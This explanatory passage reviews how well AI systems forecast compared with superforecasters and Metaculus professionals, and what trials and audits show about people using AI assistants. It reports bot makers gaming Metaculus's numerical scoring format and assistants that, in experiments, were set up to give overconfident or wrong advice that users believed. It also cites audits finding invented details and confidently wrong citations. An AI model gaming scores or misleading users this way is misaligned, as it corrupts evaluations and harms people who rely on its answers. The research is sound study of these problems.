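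The institute then opened the leaderboard to outside teams. In January 2026, two of them shared second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds. One team, xAI, gave an early version of Grok 4.20 a search tool and averaged eight forecasts. The other, a company called Cassi AI, built a system that breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news on each, and combines forecasts from several models.

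In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's newest system had overtaken the superforecasters on market questions, and 17 entries ranked above them on dataset questions on a preliminary leaderboard. The institute tested whether the leading systems' overall scores differed from the superforecasters' by more than chance would explain. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is low enough to show a difference, but this doesn't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The lower p-values for xAI and DeepMind are also consistent with a small human lead.

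The institute cautioned that the human forecasts were two years old and that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable with time. It also said that the rankings could change as more outcomes became known, and that the margins of error overlapped so much that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for quantiles, such as the value that a share price has a 95% chance of staying below. Neither seems to have produced published results by early December, so ForecastBench still provides no direct evidence on forecasts of numerical ranges.

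### Human forecasts from 2024

The most prominent critic is Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published a week after the announcement, objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. It adds that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which are more accurate than individuals.

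These are fair objections to the claim that AI has matched the best that people can do, but weaker objections to the measurement itself. On market questions, both sides are measured against market prices, so the comparison doesn't depend on a long chain of older models. In August, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173. Based on the 95% intervals that Dominus gives for the two scores, the margin of error on the difference is about ±0.024, five times the difference itself.

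The comparison would still be unfair if one side had questions on which the market is easier to beat. Dominus found that forecasters do beat the market by more when its price is close to 50%, but correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. Markets may also have become more accurate since 2024, because much more money is now traded on them. If so, beating them by the same margin in 2026 takes more skill, and the comparison understates the AI systems' skill.

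Some of the apparent change on the leaderboard is an artefact. Since March 2026, the institute has published an index on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

C is the market's average Brier score over all questions. Between April and August, C rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions came in. The superforecasters' index on market questions therefore fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. The best AI system's index rose from 75.8 to 76.6 over the same months. C affects both indexes, so its rise can't explain why the AI system overtook the superforecasters. The best AI system's adjusted score went from slightly worse than the market's to 0.022 better.

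### Questions that suit machines

The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment replies that many of them are really dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

According to Dominus, half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so the market has already nearly settled them. Scores on such questions are weak evidence of how well an agent would inform a company's decision to enter a new market, for which no such price exists.

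Superforecasters had raised similar doubts before the result. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes their comments from a survey the institute published in February 2026. Several expected AI to win early because so many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement. Another comment pointed out that with new systems entering every two weeks, one of them would eventually beat the human score by chance.

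Luck could well explain a single system ranking above the superforecasters on dataset questions. It is a less convincing explanation for 17 entries doing so, though their results are not independent. All of them are compared with the same extrapolated human score, so an error in that score would shift every comparison in the same direction.

### Copying market prices

A market price is already a good forecast, so a system can score well by repeating it. GPT-4.5 almost did this. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement didn't mention this problem.

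Cassi openly uses market prices. Its system makes its own forecast, then compares it with the market's. If the two are far apart, a model reviews the forecast and may change it. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01. The superforecasters also had the prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right."

Dominus therefore asked how much information each entrant adds to the market price. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better, after correcting for the number of tests because a few entries out of hundreds will beat the market by luck. Dominus counts 90 entries whose true edge over the market could be zero. Chance alone would make about two of those look better than the market, and Cassi and the superforecasters were the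 only two that did.

Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because other people had already singled them out. Without it, both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. The argument holds for the superforecasters, because the institute chose them as its benchmark before anyone knew their score. It is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because of its high score on largely the same questions.

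Dominus describes the comparison as a test against the price that entrants were shown, but the adjusted scores use the price ten days later, when forecasts were due. The later price is more accurate (a Brier score of 0.0767, against 0.0843), so a system that copied the price it was shown would score about 0.008 worse than the market. Some of the 442 entries may therefore have matched or beaten the price they were shown, and the best two probably beat it by more than their scores suggest. The later price is still the fairer standard for systems that can look up the current price, which is the reason the institute gave Dominus for using it.

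Dominus also works out what simple copying would score on the published index:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi's newest system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Institute's own basic models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Institute's own basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Always answering 50% | 50.0 |

Copying the market price therefore can't fully explain Cassi's score. It explains most of the basic models' performance, though they would have scored better by submitting the price unchanged. Those models have no search tool, so their score without the price is weak evidence of what an agent can do. When Wang and colleagues gave agents dated news instead of prices, the best agents roughly matched Polymarket on 54 questions.

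Good Judgment cites another test, in which the *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system only matched the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says that superforecasters beat the market, for example because they kept their forecast of a cut at 100% before the September 2025 decision, while the market was in the low 90s. But the Fed makes only about eight such decisions a year, and correctly forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064.

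Steady trading profits would be stronger evidence that AI forecasts contain information that market prices don't. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a founder's account of turning $35 into $2 million on the exchange Kalshi in seven months. Founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about them, so such stories overrepresent successes.

### Metaculus's bots against professionals

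Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same week. Its ten Pro Forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, have up to three days per question and can read and discuss one another's forecasts. Bots get the last hour and a half of that time and can't see the professionals' forecasts.

To form the bot team, Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. It combines each team's forecasts by taking the median for yes-or-no questions and averaging the distributions for numerical ones. The score for a yes-or-no question is

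100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened ÷ probability the professionals gave to it)

If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 70% probability and the bots gave it 57%, the bots score about −20. An average score of zero means the teams were equally accurate.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
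| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The first five rows are from Metaculus. The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, and the p-value given there (0.935) implies the interval in the table. Neither 2026 score differs significantly from zero or from the other. The intervals are wide enough that either the professionals or the bots could be a few points ahead.

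The improvement since mid-2025 is far too large to be chance, and the change in the mix of questions accounts for little of it. The bots do worst on multiple-choice questions, and there were fewer of these in 2026. But if the bots had kept their 2025 scores on each kind of question, the new mix would have raised their average only from −20.0 to about −18.7.

These contests avoid some of Good Judgment's objections because the people work as a team on current questions. In July, Good Judgment itself pointed to Metaculus, whose professionals had led every contest "by a large margin". That matched the results available at the time, but the spring results, published in September, contradicted it.

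Individual professionals remain hard for bots to beat. Nine of the ten scored higher than every bot on the questions they shared in spring, and four of the ten did in summer. Some of this change may be luck, because comparisons between individuals are noisier than those between teams. The professionals can also use AI tools for their research, so the human team's results may not reflect human skill alone. In 2025, those whom Metaculus asked said that learning to work together had helped them more than the tools had.

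### Numerical questions

Metaculus also asks for complete probability distributions for numbers, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Its scores by type of question are the closest thing to a live test of numerical estimation against skilled people:

| Kind of question | Bot team, April–June 2025 | Bot team, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −14.8 (55 questions) | −2.5 (63 questions) |
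| Numerical | −23.2 (21 questions) | +3.5 (21 questions) |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 (17 questions) | −5.0 (9 questions) |

Numerical questions had been one of the bots' weaknesses but became the only category in which they did better than the professionals. The spring figure leaves out six questions with a limited set of possible values, such as monthly aircraft deliveries. The overall average implies that the bots were slightly ahead on those too. Metaculus gives no uncertainty intervals for the numerical scores and advises against drawing strong conclusions from them, because one or two badly missed questions could reverse the result.

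The format also favors bots somewhat. Metaculus rejects forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range, so bots' worst mistakes don't lower their scores. Some bot makers found they could raise their scores on questions with whole-number answers by putting all the probability on whole numbers, which people drawing a curve on a screen can't easily do. Metaculus now converts such questions to a different type when it notices them.

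A positive score shows only that the bots' distributions did at least as well as the professionals'. Both could still have been poorly calibrated, with ranges that were too narrow. In QuantSightBench, single models' 90% ranges contained the truth less than 80% of the time. Averaging ten bots' distributions produces one that is wider than most of the individual distributions, which may have corrected some of that overconfidence.

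Tournament questions are also narrower than the estimates people ask for. Each has an answer that somebody will publish within months, and often there are past values that forecasters can start from. For example, the price of American petrol in April is usually close to its price in March. A tournament can't include a question about the size of a market that nobody measures, because nobody could score the answers.

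### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is the most popular contest for people on the forecasting site Metaculus. Bots may enter but can't win prizes, according to an announcement to bot makers (Metaculus, 2026). In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system from the startup Preseen came third. An AI won for the first time that summer, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

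The lead had been fairly small near the end. On 20 August, a bot called laertes had 661 points and the best human had 621 (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. De Neufville now considers them close, but describes such results as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

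A bot's high place in the Cup can overstate its forecasting skill, because rank depends partly on answering many questions, which is easy for a bot. In the spring Cup, a simple bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 participants. Only 54 participants forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also came 33rd among them.

De Neufville attributes the agents' success mainly to the amount of research they can do. An agent can do in half an hour what would take de Neufville a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in the election board's Amharic documents. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. However, agents still can't open some web pages, and they sometimes misapply probability or are too confident in their own reasoning.

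### What the best bots have in common

Until 2025, the choice of model mattered most. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which all follow the same short instructions, do one round of news search and combine five forecasts. In mid-2025, the one using OpenAI's o3 came second of 96. By spring 2026, the best of these bots came 18th of 173, because other bot makers had equally good models and used them in a longer research process.

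Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates that a good forecasting process improves accuracy about as much as nine months of model progress. A user who asks an ordinary assistant therefore shouldn't expect a tournament winner's accuracy. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

In a survey after the autumn 2025 tournament, 86% of the winning bots combined several forecasts per question. The winners made about 28 model calls per question, compared with seven for the others. They also used more research sources, although no single search provider gave a clear advantage. About a third of the winners looked up how similar past questions had turned out, which none of the other bots surveyed did.

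Some winners limited how close to 0 or 100% their bots' forecasts could go, which makes sense under the scoring rule. Raising a forecast from 98% to 99.9% gains 1.9 points if the event happens (100 × ln(0.999/0.98)) and loses 300 if it doesn't (100 × ln(0.001/0.02)). The higher forecast improves the expected score only if the chance of being wrong is below about 0.6%. A bot that misreads one question in a hundred can't be that confident in any forecast, because misreading alone puts its chance of error above that threshold.

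Some errors are specific to numeric questions. One bot lost 80 points on one question because of a units error. Several winners found the standard method for turning a model's answer into a distribution inadequate, and one did better by asking the model for a mean and a standard deviation instead of percentiles.

These patterns are only suggestive. Successful bot makers tend to do many things differently, so a survey can't show which differences helped. After the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus tested 33 features and found none significantly related to the scores after correcting for the number of tests. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation with success (0.42).

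A more controlled comparison suggests that extra reasoning helps. Metaculus ran eight pairs of its simple bots that differed only in reasoning effort, and the bot with more reasoning did better in every pair. For GPT-5.1, the average score against the other simple bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3. When Hobor and colleagues tested models from memory, more effort had no consistent effect. Forecasting bots also have news to reason about, which may be why they benefit more.

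### Pooling bots

Combining a few good bots beat relying on the best one. In spring 2026, the top bot alone would have scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. The differences among those team sizes were too small to identify the best size.

Larger teams did worse. In spring, accuracy began to fall beyond about ten bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Each additional bot was weaker than those already on the team, and the method of combining forecasts weights them all equally.

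Large teams of bots also gain little because many bots run the same few models and read the same news, so they make the same mistakes. Averaging removes only the part of the error that the answers don't share, as Fortuna and Bertalanič showed for repeated answers. The maker of the best open-source bot in the spring tournament included Grok because its errors overlapped less with those of the other models. Someone combining estimates at home is likely to gain more from three or four strong models from different companies than from dozens of runs of one model.

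### Conditional questions, long horizons and AI progress

Alexander considers AI at least as good as the best people on standard forecasting questions and asks how quickly its performance declines on other kinds. One other kind is conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only those whose conditions occur can be checked. Suppose an agent gives a 12% chance of a crash if the Democrats win and 8% if the Republicans do. If the Democrats win, only the 12% forecast can be scored, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the Republicans. But a decision-maker needs the difference of four percentage points, which depends equally on the 8%. An agent could therefore do well on every scored forecast and still be wrong about how the conditions affect the outcome.

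Long-range forecasts can be scored, but too late to be of much use. The outcomes of the spring 2026 questions on Metaculus were all known by May. ForecastBench includes questions that run for years, but when a new system joins the leaderboard, only its short-range forecasts have outcomes. By the time anyone can score its forecast about a Mars landing by 2030, newer systems will have replaced it. Skill at three-month forecasts may partly reflect faster reading of the news, which helps less with ten-year forecasts.

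Even skilled people seem to have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the institute's February 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI probably matched that score five months after the survey. Matching the score is a lower bar than clearly beating it, but all three groups now look too cautious. Extrapolating the trend gave a closer date, November 2026.

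That doesn't show how well AI systems forecast AI progress, and a single surprise is weak evidence about any forecaster. For example, a forecast made in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, and AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 5% to twenty events should expect one of them to happen.

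A forecaster's errors on twenty questions about AI are likely to be correlated, however, because someone who underestimates the pace of progress will be too low on mathematics prizes, coding tests and company revenues together. Distinguishing poor judgement from one surprising year would take forecasts from several years. Most tournaments, by contrast, spread a few hundred questions across many subjects in the news.

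## People using the assistants: trials, user reports and audits

Tournaments score agents and people separately, but most users read an agent's estimate and then accept, adjust or ignore it. A good agent may not help users who overrule it when its estimate is better than theirs, and users who notice a poor agent's mistakes may come to little harm. Randomised trials can measure how an assistant affects its users' accuracy, because chance alone decides who gets which assistant.

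### A good and a bad forecasting assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the main trial on numerical forecasts, run in November 2023. The researchers asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six numbers, including how many refugees and migrants would cross the Mediterranean to Europe that December and the dollar-rouble exchange rate at the end of the year.

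Every participant had to consult a chatbot at least once. One group used GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another used the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group used an older, weaker model instructed not to make forecasts. GPT-4 Turbo had no web access.

The researchers divided each person's errors by the spread of the control group's errors on the same question, so that they could average over questions:

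| Assistant | Average error, six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, good advice | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, bad advice | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The good assistant reduced the error by 24% and the bad one by 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet when the researchers asked the assistants directly, the bad one was further off on all six questions. Its forecast of Mediterranean arrivals was nearly six times the true number, while the good one's was 20% too high.

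One question, about Bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the network's computing power), explains part of this. Many people seem to have given the price of a bitcoin in dollars instead. The bad assistant's users made this mistake less often and gave much higher numbers, which were closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced the error by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The researchers dropped the question only after seeing the results, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one they had planned.

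The bad assistant helped either way. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that many people had no idea how large such quantities are, so even a poor estimate was better than their own. Xu and colleagues point out that the trial doesn't isolate the reason for the improvement. We also can't tell from it how either assistant compares with having none, because the control group had a chatbot too.

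The averages don't show the worst mistakes because the researchers trimmed the most extreme 5% of errors at each end in every group, although they had planned to do so only in the control group. Without the trimming, a few extreme errors would have determined the result, but those are also the errors that could harm a user most.

### When the AI is better alone

Now that the best AI systems forecast about as well as skilled people, an ordinary user can also make the AI's forecast worse. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reports a pilot study in which people forecast live Polymarket questions, with or without one of four models. The models ranged from small downloadable ones to Gemini 3 Pro. Ming then sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

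| Forecaster | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who worked through the question with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than people without it and far worse than the AI alone. Those who used it to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

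These results are too unreliable to base advice on. Ming didn't assign people to the three styles, so the best group may have contained the best forecasters. The scores also seem to vary too little. Each person forecast only ten questions, yet the 95% interval for people without AI runs from 0.144 to 0.150, which implies that individual scores typically differed by only about 0.009. Luck on ten questions would normally produce differences several times as large. Ming also excluded one participant for a Brier score below zero, which is impossible, so at least one calculation was wrong. A larger replication is in preparation.

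*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (November 2026) reports more favourable results. Small groups of sports fans made more accurate forecasts when AI agents contributed to their discussions. In 89% of responses to a survey afterwards, participants predicted that businesses would want such agents for forecasting, but this figure measures how much people liked the agents. Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial in which people make numerical estimates with a web-searching agent from late 2026.

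### Time saved and wrong numbers

The closest trial on looking up numbers is an older one, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023). In it, 90 people compared pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length, which required finding four measurements and doing the arithmetic. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and others used GPT-3.5 instructed to act as a search engine.

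People using the AI tool took 1.6 minutes per comparison, versus 3.4 minutes with ordinary search. On four routine comparisons, accuracy was about the same (95% with the tool and 92% with search). On the fifth, which the researchers chose because the tool tended to get it wrong, only 47% of people using the tool picked the right car, versus 93% with search.

The tool wrongly gave a Toyota's cargo space with the rear seats up, when the task asked for the space with the seats folded down. Of the 51 people using the tool, 30 made only one query on that comparison, and 23 of those 30 chose the wrong car. Nobody who saw a wrong measurement looked it up again. Afterwards, users of the AI tool rated its results as no less reliable than users of ordinary search rated theirs.

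As a rough estimate from these figures, if the tool got 10 of 100 such comparisons wrong, its users would save about three hours in total and make four or five more wrong choices. That may be acceptable for choosing a restaurant but not a fleet of vans.

Other trials have found similar accuracy with less effort. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) summarises one in which people did 24 tasks with both Bing's chatbot and its ordinary search. They performed equally well with each but felt more successful with the chatbot. But in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), an experiment on finding live events, people took longer with chat alone than with ordinary filters. Those who were just browsing also liked their choices less.

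Spatharioti and colleagues also tested a remedy on another 120 people, using the older GPT-3. When the tool marked in red the numbers that the model had assigned a probability of 50% or less, accuracy on the difficult comparison rose from 26% to 53%. Also marking the more probable numbers in green raised it to 58%. Most of the gain came from people making a second query.

The red marks were unusually informative in this experiment because the researchers had supplied the tool with correct measurements for everything except the first query on the difficult comparison, so low confidence and errors tended to coincide. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered hard medical questions with a model's help. They got 62–65% right when shown the model's uncertainty in any of three ways and 66% when not shown it, which was not a significant difference. The researchers suspect that the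 model's confidence was too high to be a useful warning.

### Wrong answers that people believe

Many search engines now put an AI summary above the ordinary results. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, tested what happens when that summary is wrong. They gave 261 people one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps lower back pain, and let them search the web. With ordinary results, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% when the researchers had instructed the AI to give the wrong answer in its summary. Average confidence was 5.3 out of 7 in both groups, so people didn't realize they were doing worse with the wrong summary.

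Across the trial, people who opened at least one search result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none. This doesn't prove that opening a page helps, because careful people may be more likely both to open pages and to get the answer right. A chatbot that coached people in checking sources, shown alongside the wrong summary, didn't significantly improve their answers. People spent about three minutes talking to it and opened fewer results.

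Sometimes the best answer to a request for a number is that nobody knows. AI advice seems to make people much less willing to give that answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In one of their five experiments, with 812 people:

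| Condition | Correct | "I don't know" | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 17% | 30 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 10% | 1% | 76 |
| No AI, 10 cents won or lost per answer | 33% | 21% | 38 |
| AI available, 10 cents won or lost per answer | 17% | 2% | 74 |

Financial incentives made people consult the AI slightly less and answer somewhat better, but they still almost never declined to answer. In another experiment, people were shown the advice without asking for it, and "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%. These results show the effect of bad advice but don't measure how often AI advice is bad. Several leading models of 2026 answered most of the same questions correctly.

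People can learn which assistants to trust if they find out the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for answers assigned by the researchers. With feedback after each question, people came to trust a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the wrong one persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%.

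The questions were hard enough that unaided people did no better than guessing, so they had little chance of catching the errors. Someone who asks an agent for the size of an obscure market is in much the same position and may never learn the true figure. Short-term forecasts are easier to learn from because anyone can write them down and check them later.

Doing one's own searches may also build lasting skills. In *Althea* (2026), a fact-checking trial, people who had searched for themselves judged 77% of claims correctly at a follow-up, against about 58% for those who had used a chatbot. But only 46% of the self-search group returned for the follow-up, compared with 71–75% of the chatbot groups. If the less diligent searchers dropped out, the true advantage is smaller.

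### Squiggle AI and estimation models

Trials need short tasks with known answers. User reports cover longer work, such as modeling whether a project is worth its cost, but they can't show whether the result is more accurate.

QURI's *Introducing Squiggle AI* describes one such tool, built on the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The user types a question, and the model writes a program in Squiggle, a language for calculating with probability distributions. The system runs the program, has the model fix any errors, and can then have it revise suspicious results. A full run usually takes less than three minutes and costs 10 to 35 cents.

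Ozzie Gooen, the tool's developer and main user, reports that building a model used to take two or three hours and now takes 10 to 30 minutes, but this is one person's impression of their own product. QURI had no quantitative measure of output quality, partly because most questions about cost-effectiveness have no known right answer. It warns that the tool's models are often highly overconfident, leave out important considerations and can reach very different results from one run to the next. Squiggle AI doesn't search the web, so users have to supply their own data.

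The main advantage of such a program is that users can see and change its assumptions. One example estimates that a ten-person non-profit would get back about ten times what it pays for Slack, a messaging service. This estimate depends mainly on the assumption that a searchable chat history saves each user one to four hours a month. If it saves only 15 minutes, the return falls to roughly the cost of the subscription.

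In a forum discussion, Ozzie Gooen argues that language models are very good at the early stage of a Fermi estimate, thinking of ways to break the problem down. Another user had found it hard to get convincing probabilities from them. Evidence from small models supports the second user, since Fortuna and Bertalanič traced those models' worst errors to the choice of factors. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more capable than those models, and a person who edits the program can remove a bad factor.

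### A forecast for 2040

Alexander tried FutureSearch's forecasting agent in July 2026, at the company's invitation. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, so the question was whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 worth of credits, the agent gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources.

A user can check some of the agent's reasoning. The agent argued that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that the project's own timetable leaves little room for trials and approval, and that a 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet light found no significant reduction in infections. Each claim has a source the user can open, although spending one minute on each of the 212 sources would take about three and a half hours. The user can also check whether the agent understood the question. The agent pointed out that the US doesn't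 routinely count colds, so nobody may be able to tell whether the rate has halved.

The 7% estimate itself is much harder to check. Alexander asked the same question of Preseen's system, which gave 8.8%, and of a human superforecaster, who gave 5–10% depending on how the question is interpreted. This agreement makes a gross error less likely. But the two AI systems may rely on similar models and read the same pages, and all three forecasters could share a mistaken assumption about medical progress. Even in 2040, a single outcome will provide little evidence about whether 7% was a better estimate than 3% or 15%.

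FutureSearch gave a 1% chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, and Preseen gave 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, set these answers aside because the systems have not proved themselves on questions of this kind. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the question about colds, where the answer was easier to accept, and Alexander admits that this is "a bad look".

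### Audits of news answers and citations

Audits examine the products people use. They can show how often an answer or its citation is wrong, but auditors rarely ask people the same questions, so audits don't show whether a person with a search engine would do better.

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Of all the answers, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading citations, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

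Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%. The results were somewhat better than in a BBC study earlier the same year. Broadcasters have an interest in showing that assistants misuse their work. A faulty citation also doesn't necessarily mean that the answer is wrong, so the 20% figure is more relevant to someone who only wants a fact, and the 31% figure to someone who needs to cite it.

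Audits that test only attribution have found even higher error rates. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites two by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. In the first, soon after its launch, ChatGPT Search had to identify the sources of 200 quotations and confidently gave wrong answers for 146. In the second, in 2025, AI search engines cited the wrong news source 60% of the time, and Grok did so 94% of the time. Tracing a quotation to its source is a harder and narrower task than answering a question about the news, so these rates don't apply to ordinary answers.

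All these audits tested products from 2025 or earlier. Suzgun and colleagues found a lower error rate, 12%, in February 2026, but they used a multiple-choice test, so the result doesn't prove that assistants have improved.
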